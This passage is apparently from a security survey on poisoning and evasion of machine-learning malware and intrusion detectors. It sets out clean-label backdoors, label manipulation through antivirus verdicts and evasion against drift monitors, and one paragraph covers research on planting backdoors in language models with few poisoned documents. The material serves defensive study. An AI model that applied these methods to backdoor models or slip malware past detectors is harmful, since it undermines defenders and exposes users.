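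Let *F* be a detector trained on clean data and *F*_b the backdoored version. If *x* is an ordinary input and *x*_t is a malicious input with the trigger, the attacker wants

*F*_b(*x*) = *F*(*x*), *F*(*x*_t) = malicious, *F*_b(*x*_t) = benign.

The equation *F*_b(*x*) = *F*(*x*) means that the backdoored detector keeps its accuracy on clean data. The condition that *F*(*x*_t) is malicious means that a clean detector would still catch the item with the trigger. If it did not, the trigger would evade detection without any poisoning.

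A learning algorithm can meet these conditions because it minimises the total error over clean and poisoned examples:

total error = Σ_clean *L*(*F*(*x*), *y*) + Σ_poisoned *L*(*F*(*x*_p), benign).

Here *L* is the penalty for a wrong verdict, *y* is the label of a clean example, and *x*_p is a poisoned example with the trigger. The trigger rarely occurs in clean examples, so the model can learn to treat it as a sign that an example is harmless and still classify the clean examples correctly.

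Ordinary testing therefore cannot rule out a backdoor. If *F* and *F*_b agree on every clean file, they get the same score on any clean test set, however large, even if the trigger works every time. The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of malicious items with the trigger that the detector accepts as benign, but a defender can measure it only after finding the trigger.

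### Poisoning with correct labels

Severi and colleagues showed how an attacker can implant a backdoor by uploading files to a malware feed, without controlling how the files are labelled. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs and uploads them, and antivirus products correctly label them benign. A detector trained on these programs learns to associate the trigger with benign software. The attacker then adds the same trigger to malware so that the detector will classify it as benign. This is called clean-label poisoning, and checking the labels does not expose it because they are all correct.

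The detector is more likely to learn the trigger when little other evidence competes with it. The poisoned files cluster in feature space and have the most influence where few ordinary files have similar values or where the detector is unsure. Severi and colleagues looked for suitable features with SHAP, which divides a detector's score among its features to show which ones pushed the verdict towards malicious or benign.

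Severi and colleagues attacked detectors for Windows programs, PDF documents and Android apps. They also modelled weaker attackers, including one with only part of the training data, one who does not know the model's structure, and one who can change only features that can be altered without breaking the program. They concluded that complete defence is difficult, especially when the poisoned files resemble ordinary benign software, which is very varied.

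More recent work examines which files the attacker should poison and which values the trigger should have. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, kept the trigger's features fixed and varied the values. They poisoned 1% of the training data, using either random benign files or benign files that resemble malware. A malware-like benign file lies close to the detector's decision boundary, so the trigger is more likely to tip the verdict. These are the results for 64-bit Windows programs from EMBER2024, with Isolation Forest as the outlier filter:

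| Trigger values | Benign files poisoned | Attack success | Poisoned files the filter caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | random | 15.7% | 100% |
| Rare | similar to malware | 99.1% | 100% |
| Common together in benign files | random | 11.4% | 2.8% |
| Common together in benign files | similar to malware | 98.9% | 10.3% |

In this experiment, the choice of files accounts for most of the attack's success, and the choice of values accounts for most of its concealment. The success rates were measured on detectors trained on all the poisoned files, so the 99.1% rate does not apply to a defender whose filter has removed them all. Concealment is not entirely new, since one of the methods from Severi and colleagues' original work succeeded 86.9% of the time on the 2018 version of EMBER without the filter catching any of its poisoned files. Utomo and colleagues worked only in feature space and did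 not alter any actual programs.

Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, altered harmless programs rather than looking for ones that resembled malware. They changed each program until the current detector gave it a high malware score, then added the trigger. They sampled 1,000 altered programs for each of two variants, and a file parser could still read all of them, but they did not run the programs to check that they still worked.

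They also submitted 100 altered programs per variant to VirusTotal, where on average about 0.5 antivirus products flagged each one. Under EMBER2024's labelling rules, only 1% of the programs would count as malicious, and some others would be excluded as disputed cases.

With 320 poisoned files in a training set of 32,000, the two variants had average success rates of 73% and 65% on MalConv, a detector that reads a program's raw bytes, compared with 5% for the trigger alone. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points over five runs. On MalConvGCG, a later version of the detector, success rose only from about 10% to 14%. However, another research group's trigger reached 65% on MalConvGCG alone and more than 99% when combined with the altered programs, so the later version is not generally safe.

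### Making antivirus products assign the wrong label

An attacker can also cause wrong labels without access to the labelling process. Antivirus products still rely heavily on patterns in small parts of a file, whereas a learned detector combines evidence from much larger parts. Changing a few bytes can therefore reverse the antivirus verdict but hardly move the file in feature space. If the training set contains enough mislabelled near-copies of a program, the detector will misclassify the original too.

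*Trust Under Siege* (2025) demonstrates this with Android apps. Changing 0.015% of the training data was enough to reverse the detector's classification of chosen benign apps, and anomaly detectors did not find the changes. The targeted apps were not altered, so their developers could not have prevented the damage to their reputation. Yang and colleagues point out that the method hides malicious content in a part of an app that antivirus products scan but common feature extractors skip. The method would lose this advantage against a detector that reads that part.

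Yang and colleagues developed an attack on Windows programs that does not depend on such a blind spot and can also make malware look benign. They chose 60 targets, half malware and half benign, and added altered copies with wrong labels to the training data of eight detectors. The labels came either from Microsoft Defender alone or from 13 antivirus products together, in which case a file counted as benign only if all 13 accepted it.

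| Poisoned files per target | Share of training data, per target | Share of training data, all targets | Success, Defender labels | Success, 13-product labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 64.6% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 79.8% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 97.9% | 92.1% |

An attack counted as successful if the detector misclassified the unaltered target. The 0.06% poisoning budget in the paper's abstract is for one target. The attack on all 60 targets used 3.71% of the training data. Average F1 on clean files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

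In a smaller test on VirusTotal, Yang and colleagues showed that an attacker can get harmless software labelled malicious on a real labelling service, but not that malware can get a benign label there. For 30 altered benign programs, the average number of products that raised an alarm rose from 0 to 25.9, well above the common threshold of about 10 for a malicious label. For 30 altered malware samples, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, so they would still count as malicious. A delayed rescan, as in EMBER2024, might also correct some false alarms, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

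The altered malware does not have to run, because the attacker needs it only as training data. Running suspicious files in a sandbox could therefore fail to detect it, since a broken sample would do nothing malicious there and might seem correctly labelled as benign.

### How little poison is enough

Network detectors can be vulnerable to much smaller amounts of poison. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and implanted backdoors that make it classify attack flows as benign. They assumed an attacker with limited control over the training data and no direct access to the model's internals. They report that poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, or 100 flows in ten million, was enough to create an effective backdoor.

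The amount of poison needed depends on the feature that carries the trigger. Some timing features gave nearly the highest possible success at the lowest poisoning rates, whereas features that count packets per second needed much more poison. Success also rises steeply with the poisoning rate. For password-guessing attacks, Spelter and colleagues report success rates of 28% at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, 79% at 0.002% and 100% at 0.005%. So 0.001% is the lower end of what can work, and some backdoors fail most of the time at that rate.

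The attack may be harder outside the laboratory. Spelter and colleagues describe changes to features of flow records, but a real attacker can change only the packets that the records summarise. Høyheim and colleagues regard direct changes to flow records as unrealistic for this reason. An attacker can delay their own packets but has less control over the timing of the victim's replies, which was one of the most effective carriers of the trigger. Spelter and colleagues do not say whether their attacker changes labels. Attack classes in testbed datasets often consist of nearly identical flows, so a trigger that works on one flow probably works on most others.

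*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested how many poisoned documents are needed to plant a backdoor in a language model. The number stayed nearly constant across models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would mean that the largest training set required about 43 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. The researchers observed the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task.

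The finding matters to security teams because the size of a training set may offer little protection by itself. It does not show how easily an attacker can get documents past a model developer's filters, whether the pattern holds for models with more than 13 billion parameters, or how poisoning affects a security task such as analysing alerts. Unlike prompt injection, a backdoor of this kind would already be in the model when an organisation installs it.

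### Provenance records and signed data

The NSA guidance recommends recording where each piece of training data came from and every change made to it. The record should be a signed ledger in which users can add entries but cannot alter existing ones unnoticed. Comparing a file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the hash recorded earlier shows whether the file has changed. A digital signature also shows who approved the file. The guidance recommends that the data's original owner sign the first version and that anyone who changes it sign the new one. Lasting changes made for augmentation should be recorded as separate entries.

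These measures work well against a fake copy of a public dataset if the original publisher has signed the real one. They also make repairs easier, because an analyst who finds one poisoned file can use the record to find everything else from the same source.

But a signature shows only that data have not changed since they were signed. A malware feed can record, sign and deliver a file that was already hostile when the attacker uploaded it. Under the guidance, organisations should therefore also check datasets for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting them, and consider requiring formal certification from suppliers. The certificates would cover only known compromised data, so they would offer little protection against a new attack.

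For a language model or a generator trained elsewhere, the guidance recommends asking the developer for assurances about the training data and being cautious if the developer gives none. A security team can rarely check such assurances itself.

The main drawback of strict provenance rules is lost variety. A company that accepted only files from trusted partners would exclude most of this poison, but also many of the unusual benign programs it needs to avoid false alarms. Yang and colleagues suggest a compromise in which companies label public submissions as public and limit the number or training weight of near-identical files. They also recommend further checks on files that antivirus products disagree about or whose labels suddenly change. Limits on near-copies would have to be strict, because five poisoned files per target were enough for a 56% success rate in their experiment.

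### Filtering outliers

Filters search the training data for records that differ from the rest of their class. They require no clean reference data or knowledge of the trigger, and they can run before every training session. Many discard a fixed share of the data, even when none of it is poisoned. The genuine records they remove are likely to be unusual ones, which are often the hardest to replace.

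In tests by Utomo and colleagues, Isolation Forest caught all the poisoned records with rare values but at most about 10% of those whose values commonly occur together. Two other filters showed the same tendency. Spectral Signature, which looks for a direction in feature space that many poisoned records share, caught 59% to 98% of the more conspicuous poison and less than 10% of the best-concealed kinds. A defender who tests a filter only against crude poison will therefore overestimate how well it works.

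Filters also did little against wrong antivirus labels. Yang and colleagues tested five filters that removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. The poison made up less than 4% of the training data, so an accurate filter could have removed nearly all of it. Yet with labels from 13 products, the attack succeeded against 82% to 87% of the targets, compared with 92% without a defence. In a few cases, it succeeded more often after filtering. The filters detect abnormal records, but the poisoned files were almost indistinguishable from normal ones in feature space.

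Defenders can also inspect files when the detector is in use. STRIP mixes each input with clean material and checks whether the verdict stays unusually stable, which may mean a trigger controls it. Xin and colleagues adapted STRIP to malware, and it missed every file with the trigger even when they set it to reject 5% of clean files. Unlike in the image tasks for which STRIP was developed, the trigger did not make the verdicts consistently stable.

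### Comparison with a clean baseline

Another approach is to train a second model on a small set of trusted data and compare it with the suspect model. Spelter and colleagues use a distilled baseline, which has the same structure as the suspect model and learns to imitate the expected behaviour of a clean detector. They change one feature at a time in both models and record δ, the smallest change that makes a large share of malicious flows look benign, and *A*, the highest attack success rate they can reach through that feature.

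For feature *i*, let *d*_i be the difference in δ between the two models and *a*_i the difference in *A*. After dividing each by its largest value over all features, they compute

score_i = [*d*_i + *a*_i + √(*d*_i² + *a*_i²)] / 3.

A high score marks a feature that affects the two models very differently. The comparison is necessary because even clean detectors can be very sensitive to a single feature. In one backdoored model, a search without the baseline ranked the poisoned feature 21st, and adding the baseline moved it to first, with a score of 0.986.

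In one of Spelter and colleagues' examples, the poisoned feature scored 0.889 and came second to an innocent feature with 0.914, although they state that the poisoned feature always stands out. The formula also gives some feature a high score even if neither model has a backdoor, because dividing by the largest value always produces a 1. If the two models differ at all in both quantities, the top score is at least 2/3. A defender would need to compare several clean models to learn what score is suspicious, and Spelter and colleagues do not report such a test.

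This method requires trusted data, access to the suspect model and enough computing time to test every feature. Spelter and colleagues consider it suitable for periodic checks, for example when a detector is due for retraining. Triggers that combine several features are harder to find, because changing any one feature may have little effect.

### Removing the network paths a backdoor uses

Once analysts have identified a trigger, they may be able to remove its effect without training a new model. Høyheim and colleagues do this for neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. For any one flow, many units are therefore inactive, and the flow affects the verdict only through active paths, chains of connections between active units. On these paths the network behaves like a simple weighted sum, so feature *j* contributes

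φ_j = β_j*x*_j,

where *x*_j is the feature's value and β_j is its weight for this particular flow.

Høyheim and colleagues calculate how much each feature contributes to the verdict for many flows, then group flows with similar contributions. If a backdoor is present, the benign verdicts in one group may depend mainly on one or two features. An analyst inspects that group and decides whether there is an innocent explanation. If not, the method deletes the connections that the backdoor uses between the suspicious features and the first hidden layer.

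They tested this on a dataset of about 1.9 million flows from simulated attacks on a small company network. They placed a trigger in 1% of the flows and relabelled the malicious ones as benign. The trigger used one or two features based on the time-to-live value.

| Trigger | Recall before repair, clean flows | Recall before repair, with trigger | Recall after repair, clean flows | Recall after repair, with trigger |
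|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 91.3% | 5.2% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Two features | 90.9% | 0.0% | 90.9% | 90.5% |

The repair almost completely restored detection without retraining or a clean dataset. It required access to the model and to enough data containing the trigger, which a company that downloads a finished model may not have. The analyst also needs to know the network well, because the method cannot distinguish a backdoor from an accidental shortcut, which models often learn from testbed datasets. A defender may want to remove both.

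The test was relatively easy. The trigger used values that did not occur in the ordinary flows, so listing each feature's values would have exposed it. The test also included about 19,000 poisoned flows. At the 0.001% rate that Spelter and colleagues tested, there would be only about 19, too few for the method, which considered only paths with more than 50 flows. A defender could lower that limit, but would then have more accidental differences to examine.

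Fine-pruning works similarly but removes whole units and then trains the network briefly on clean data. Its results differ greatly between studies. Spelter and colleagues reduced attack success on password-guessing flows to between 1% and 3% at four of five poisoning rates, but at the fifth, 0.005%, the backdoor still worked 26% of the time. Xin and colleagues lowered attack success on MalConv only from 95% to 89%.

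A likely reason is that Spelter and colleagues had already located the trigger and removed the units that responded to it. Xin and colleagues removed units that were mostly inactive on clean files. This method requires no knowledge of the trigger, but it works only if the backdoor relies on those units. Fine-pruning is therefore most useful after another method has found the trigger.

### Retraining

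Training a new model on clean data is the most thorough repair, but it requires the defender to know which data are clean. Analysts can delete every suspicious record, at the risk of losing useful examples, or correct the labels by hand, which takes much longer. A buyer who receives only the finished model can do neither. Retraining from the same feed can also poison the new model, because the feed may still contain the attacker's files or have received new ones.

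Some training methods try to separate poisoned examples from clean ones automatically. Anti-Backdoor Learning assumes that a model learns poisoned examples unusually quickly, so it sets aside the examples with the lowest error and trains the model to forget them. In Xin and colleagues' tests, it identified none of the 320 poisoned files in the training data for MalConv and 8 of the 320 for MalConvGCG. MalConv's accuracy on clean files fell from 98.9% to 56.0%, and the backdoor still worked almost every time. On MalConvGCG the backdoor disappeared, but accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Xin and colleagues had designed the poisoned programs to resemble malware despite their benign labels, so the model did not learn them unusually quickly.

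Another method splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their votes. A few poisoned files can then mislead only a few of the models. Yang and colleagues used five parts, but their attack supplied 100 files per target, or about 20 per part if spread evenly. Each model was therefore trained on about the same proportion of poison as a single model trained on all the data, and the attack succeeded against 86% of targets with labels from 13 products. More parts would help against small amounts of poison, but each model would have less data to learn from.

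### How realistic the attacks are

The studies make different assumptions about what an attacker can see and change:

| Study | Access the attacker needs | Poison used |
|---|---|---|
| Utomo and colleagues | Training data, to select features, values and files | 1% of the training data |
| Xin and colleagues | The detector's scores before its next update | from 320 files (1%) |
| Yang and colleagues | Antivirus verdicts only | 5 to 100 files per target |
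| Spelter and colleagues | Limited control over the training data | from 0.001% of flows |
| Høyheim and colleagues | Control over some flows and their labels | 1% of flows |

The attack by Yang and colleagues needs the least knowledge, because anyone can submit files for scanning and see the verdicts. It still depends on the victim collecting those files and accepting their labels. Xin and colleagues' attack requires far more queries to its target. With their settings, preparing one file takes about 1,000 scores from the detector, so 320 files take at least 320,000. A vendor could make this harder by limiting queries or showing only verdicts instead of scores. An attacker might then prepare the files on a surrogate model, but that could make them less effective.

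Another open question is how the number of poisoned files needed for a backdoor grows with the size of the training set. If a backdoor needs 1% of a commercial training set of 100 million files, the attacker has to upload a million programs, and someone would probably notice. If the required number is nearly constant, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, a few hundred might be enough. Utomo, Yang and Xin and their colleagues did not test this by enlarging the clean training set while keeping the number of poisoned files fixed.

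None of the five studies in the table documents poisoning of a security product in use. The researchers trained their own detectors and added the poison themselves, which Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Yang and colleagues came closest to a real attack by submitting files to VirusTotal, but they checked only the verdicts, not whether the files ended up in anyone's training data.

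This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. A successful backdoor does not lower accuracy on clean data, and a company that discovers one may not want to disclose it. When a detector misses a piece of malware, investigators may suspect evasion first, because it can produce the same result without access to the training data.

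## Evading a trained detector, and how detectors are hardened

An attacker who cannot influence the training data can still change a malicious file or connection until the trained detector classifies it as benign. This requires no backdoor because every detector misclassifies some inputs, and the attacker only has to find a misclassified version that still carries out the attack.

### The smallest change that works

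Suppose a detector gives an item with features *x* the score *s*(*x*) and raises an alert if the score is above a threshold *t*. For a malicious item that raises an alert, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to *s*(*x* + δ) ≤ *t* and *x* + δ ∈ *W*.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and *W* is the set of feature values that a working version of the attack can have.

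Suppose a detector computes the score 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ from two features, and a malicious item scores 10 above the threshold. The score falls fastest when both features decrease in proportion to their weights. The shortest change that reaches the threshold therefore has length 10 / √(3² + 4²) = 2. It lowers the first feature by 1.2 and the second by 1.6, which reduces the score by 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10.

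| What the attacker can change | Smallest change that evades the detector |
|---|---|
| Both features, in either direction | 2 |
| Only the first feature | 10 / 3 ≈ 3.33 |
| Both features, but only upwards | none, because both weights are positive |

A test that lets the attacker change every feature freely would give a distance of 2 in all three cases. This is one reason results in feature space overstate the danger. Malware authors are often in the situation shown in the last row, because adding material to a program is easy but removing parts of it may break it.

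### From feature values to a working attack

Software can compute features from a file, but it usually cannot compute a file from a list of features. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, examine what this means for evasion. An attacker has to alter the file and then check which features it has. A change can also affect features the attacker did not mean to alter. For example, adding a call to a system function requires valid parameters and perhaps more code, and these can alter other features. If lowering the two features in the example also raised the second one by 0.5, the score would rise by 2 and the detector would still raise an alert. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore describe an attacker who lowers the score as far as possible instead of stopping at the threshold.

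They prove that a working evasive file can exist only if some permitted change of features evades the detector. Such a change guarantees that the file can exist if the attacker can also produce every permitted combination of feature values. Producing every combination is realistic for a digital image, where each pixel can change independently, but rarely for software. A successful feature-space attack therefore does not prove that anyone could build the corresponding file.

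Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that a real attack has to satisfy:

| Constraint | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available changes | The attacker can make the change automatically | Adding code to a program without removing any |
| Preserved function | The altered item passes tests of its original behaviour | The program gives the same output for the same test input |
| Plausibility | A person who inspects the item finds nothing odd | Source code still looks handwritten |
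| Survival of preprocessing | Clean-up before classification does not undo the change | Removing unused code leaves the item as it was |

No general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so tests are needed to check that a modified program still functions as before. Checking that it looks plausible often requires human judgement. Some published attacks fail one of these requirements. For example, one earlier method added entries to the list of permissions that an Android app requests, but a simple check for unused permissions would remove them.

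Pierazzi and colleagues then built an attack on Android detectors that meets all four constraints. It copies working code from benign apps into malware and removes nothing. In experiments with about 170,000 apps, they evaded DREBIN, a linear detector, and a hardened version called Sec-SVM, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Preparing an app took a few minutes on average. The constraints therefore make evasion harder but do not rule it out. The researchers assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, and they targeted only detectors that examine an app without running it.

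Arithmetic can expose some impossible network flows because many features depend on others. Bytes per second, for example, must equal total bytes divided by duration. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) altered attack flows from the corrected CIC-IDS2017 dataset and checked eight such relations. On average, 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke a given relation, depending on the method and the size of the change. Zaro then repeated most of the attacks, recalculating the dependent features after every step. The worst detection rates for changes of moderate size moved by at most 3.4 percentage points, and not always in the same direction, so the inconsistent features had not made the attacks look much stronger than they were. This was still a test in feature space, because even flows with consistent features may not correspond to any possible sequence of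 packets.

### Full knowledge, queries and surrogate models

An attacker with full knowledge of a neural network can compute its gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each feature. In the linear example, the gradient is (3, 4). The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes all features once by a fixed amount, each in the direction that lowers the score. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns the features to the permitted range after each one. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), which covers Windows malware, notes that gradients also help against detectors with hand-designed features, provided the attacker can make the resulting changes to the file.

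An attacker who can only query the detector changes one feature at a time and keeps each change that lowers the score. This method also works on decision trees, which have no useful gradient because their score stays constant until a feature crosses a split. An attacker with no access to the detector can train a surrogate model, prepare evasive inputs on it and hope they also evade the target.

Zaro compared these approaches on two neural networks, with thresholds that gave a false positive rate of about 1%. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, mainly those that depend on the attacker's own packets. A limit of 0.2 on the study's scale lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature, and a limit of 0.5 lets them multiply it by about five. The table gives the share of altered attack flows that the detectors still caught.

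| Attack | Convolutional network, limit 0.2 | Convolutional network, limit 0.5 | Transformer, limit 0.2 | Transformer, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 99.9% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| PGD through a surrogate | 99.7% | 75.8% | 99.7% | 97.4% |
| PGD with full knowledge | 97.0% | 22.0% | 98.7% | 82.4% |
| Queries that return scores | 90.9% | 18.7% | 94.6% | 66.7% |

Random changes of the same size had little effect, so the attacks succeeded because of the direction of their changes. The query attack did better than PGD with full knowledge, but an attacker with full knowledge could also run the query attack, so this result does not show that knowing less is an advantage. The query attack also ran on a smaller sample, 2,253 flows instead of 14,642, with a smaller share from the two denial-of-service families.

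Zaro also tested two detectors made of many decision trees, a random forest and XGBoost. Both still caught at least 99% of the altered flows at the larger limit, even when the attack used a search designed for trees.

### Adversarial traffic from a diffusion model

Large, unnatural changes may evade the detector but still be caught by a filter that looks for altered inputs. NetDiffuser, the system by Kumar and colleagues, is designed to avoid this by keeping the altered flows close to real traffic. It first groups strongly correlated features, such as the mean and maximum gap between packets, and leaves these groups unchanged. It can change only the relatively independent features, which number between 16 and 30 depending on the dataset.

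A diffusion model trained on real flows then adds noise to a flow and removes it step by step. After each denoising step, a gradient attack such as FGSM or PGD changes the independent features to push the detector towards a wrong verdict. The next denoising step pulls the flow back towards realistic values. The researchers assumed an attacker with full access to the detector, but say the method could also use a surrogate's gradients or gradients estimated from queries.

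Kumar and colleagues tested NetDiffuser against MANDA, a filter that removes suspected adversarial flows before they reach the detector. The results below are for its FGSM version. Accuracy with the filter covers only the flows that MANDA lets through.

| Dataset and detector | Accuracy, no attack | FGSM, no filter | FGSM, with filter | NetDiffuser, no filter | NetDiffuser, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
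| UNSW-NB15, one hidden layer | 89.12% | 16.43% | 62.23% | 65.71% | 46.84% |
| CIC-IDS2017, one hidden layer | 95.30% | 5.59% | 70.96% | 70.10% | 70.29% |
| CIC-DDoS2019, five hidden layers | 99.82% | 66.04% | 94.25% | 97.39% | 64.37% |

The paper defines the attack's success rate as the relative loss of accuracy with the filter in place. NetDiffuser's success rate was 47.5% on UNSW-NB15, compared with 30.2% for plain FGSM. On CIC-IDS2017 the difference was less than one percentage point. The "29.93%" improvement in the abstract is the largest difference in percentage points, a rise from 5.58% to 35.51% in the last row.

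That row is weak evidence of evasion. Without the filter, the detector still classified 97.39% of NetDiffuser's flows correctly, so the attack itself lowered accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points. Most of the reported success appeared after MANDA had removed flows, probably including many that the detector would have got right. Accuracy also counts errors on benign flows, so it does not show how much malicious traffic got through.

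There is better evidence that NetDiffuser's flows are hard to recognise. On UNSW-NB15, a second filter called Artifact separated plain FGSM flows from clean ones almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.999, but did no better than guessing on NetDiffuser's flows (0.502). For MANDA, the AUC fell from 0.918 to 0.758. But an attacker does not necessarily control a feature just because it is statistically independent. Kumar and colleagues give the example of the smallest packet in the victim's replies, whose size the attacker cannot set directly.

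### Evading a classifier and a drift detector together

Some organisations use a separate model, called a drift detector, to find files that no longer resemble the training data, and have analysts inspect the most unusual ones. An attacker then has to get malware past the malware classifier without the drift detector flagging it. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested this on Windows programs from BODMAS and Android apps from AndroZoo.

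The assumed attacker knows 10% of the training data and uses it to build surrogate models. The attacker then computes one fixed change and applies it to every malware sample. Feature values can only increase, and for Windows programs only 17 of the 2,381 features can change without breaking the file. The table shows how often the change got malware past the classifier alone, for two kinds of surrogate. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it.

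| Dataset | Limit on the change | Surrogate classifier | Surrogate autoencoder (larger version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS | 0.25 | 77.7% | 79.1% |
| BODMAS | 1 | 100% | 99.997% |
| AndroZoo | 50 features | 72.1% | 71.2% |
| AndroZoo | 500 features | 98.9% | 94.9% |

These surrogate attacks transferred far better than Zaro's. One likely reason is that the changes could be much larger. Yang, Lie and Papernot scaled the BODMAS features so that each ran from 0 to 1 in the training data, and a limit of 1 equals that entire range. They also changed only the features and did not build altered programs.

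The first of the two drift detectors was CADE, which also appeared in Flood and colleagues' study of dataset errors. It uses an autoencoder to reduce each sample to a few numbers and calculates a centre for each class. If *d* is a sample's distance from a class centre and *m* is the median distance for that class's training samples, its anomaly score for the class is

|*d* − *m*| / (*bm*),

where *b* is a constant. CADE uses the lowest score over all classes, so a sample counts as drifting only if it fits none of them. The other detector, Transcendent, compares a sample's distance from the boundary between the classes with the distances of training samples. It treats a sample as typical if it lies well inside its predicted class and does not resemble the other one.

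In most experiments, the analysts inspected the 500 most unusual samples, about 8% of the new Windows files or 12% of the new Android apps. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the malware benign and the analysts did not inspect it.

With CADE in place, the attack's overall success rate rose at first but fell as the changes grew larger, because extreme values pushed the malware away from both class centres. On AndroZoo, attacks built with two of the three surrogates succeeded less often with 100 altered features than with 50. Success could rise again when the attacker chose from 1,000 influential features instead of 200, since this made it easier to find changes that looked both benign and ordinary.

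Large changes prepared on a surrogate classifier moved the malware far into the benign side of the boundary. Transcendent treats that position as typical of a benign file, whereas the same malware might be too far from the benign centre for CADE. Attackers did much better still when Transcendent took its measurements from an ordinary classifier instead of an autoencoder. A drift detector therefore adds more protection if it learns to represent the data differently from the classifier.

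Yang, Lie and Papernot found a similar effect when they planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Adding more poisoned samples sometimes reduced the attack's overall success rate. They explain that the autoencoder has to keep the samples distinguishable and runs out of space near the benign centre. Their distance measurements support this for a small autoencoder trained on BODMAS. In a larger one, the triggered malware moved closer to the benign centre as poisoned samples increased from 100 to 1,000, so the protection depends on the autoencoder's size.

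### What real attackers do

All these experiments assume an attacker with considerable skill in machine learning. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a collaboration between universities and companies including Meta and Norton, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) question whether such attackers are common and conclude that real attackers mostly use simple tactics to get past machine-learning systems. Their evidence includes 100 evasive phishing pages and the submissions to a 2021 anti-phishing challenge.

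*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to network detectors. Outsiders do not have a deployed model's gradients, cannot readily query it, and must work with features that constrain one another. The paper considers the most practical attack to be blind changes, which need neither knowledge of the model nor queries to it. Such changes can evade a detector that relies on a dataset artefact, as Flood and colleagues showed for UNSW-NB15. In Zaro's experiment, however, random changes left detection at 96.7% or higher.

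The argument is limited partly because the evidence from Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues concerns phishing, and *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) notes that network detection was not their main subject. As with poisoning, the lack of known cases is also only moderate evidence, because investigators may be unable to tell how an attacker prepared malware that a detector missed.

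Attackers can also search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random variations and keeps the best one, which is much the same strategy as a gradient attack. Defenders should probably prioritise defending against simple, low-effort changes, but gradient attacks remain useful in testing because they find weaknesses efficiently.

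### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training adds deliberately altered examples to the training process. If *f* is the detector with parameters θ, *L* is the penalty for a wrong verdict on an example *x* with label *y*, and Δ is the set of permitted changes, training solves

min over θ of E[max over δ ∈ Δ of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*)].

The inner step searches for the change that makes each example hardest to classify. The outer step adjusts the detector to handle these worst cases, and the two steps alternate throughout training. Training takes much longer because the inner search runs again for each batch.

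In the linear example, an attacker who can change each feature by at most 0.5 can lower the score by at most 0.5 × (3 + 4) = 3.5. The malicious item that started 10 above the threshold would still be at least 6.5 above it, but one that started only 2 above could evade detection. Adversarial training penalises the second case and so favours smaller weights or wider margins.

An operator could get the same guarantee for this linear detector by lowering the threshold by 3.5. Every malicious item above the old threshold would then stay above the new one after the worst permitted change. But the detector would also flag every benign item that scored up to 3.5 points below the old threshold. In a network with a million flows a day, if 0.5% of the benign flows fell into that band, analysts would get about 5,000 more false alerts daily. Retraining can often give a better compromise than a lower threshold,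 but it cannot separate attacks from benign items when permitted changes can give them the same features.

Flood measured how adversarial training affects the accuracy of detectors for denial-of-service attacks. Ordinary training gave an accuracy above 0.99 on the training data, and adversarial training based on expert rules reduced it to between 0.88 and 0.96. Flood attributes the higher figure to overfitting, because the ordinary detector did poorly on other datasets. If a detector with 0.96 accuracy made errors equally often on malicious and benign flows, it would raise about 40,000 false alerts a day on a network with a million daily flows.

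The permitted changes also determine what the detector learns. Flood compared ordinary training, standard adversarial training with small changes to each example, and adversarial training that followed rules about how attacks behave. Flood trained all three detectors on CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on denial-of-service traffic from another dataset. The F1 scores for ordinary training and rule-based adversarial training come from CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

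| Training method | F1 on the other dataset |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.56 |
| Adversarial, small changes around each example | 0.58 |
| Adversarial, changes based on expert rules | 0.91 |

Examples made by slightly changing known flows barely helped the detector on a different network. The rules produced more informative examples because they described properties that the attacks should share across networks, such as rapidly repeated requests.

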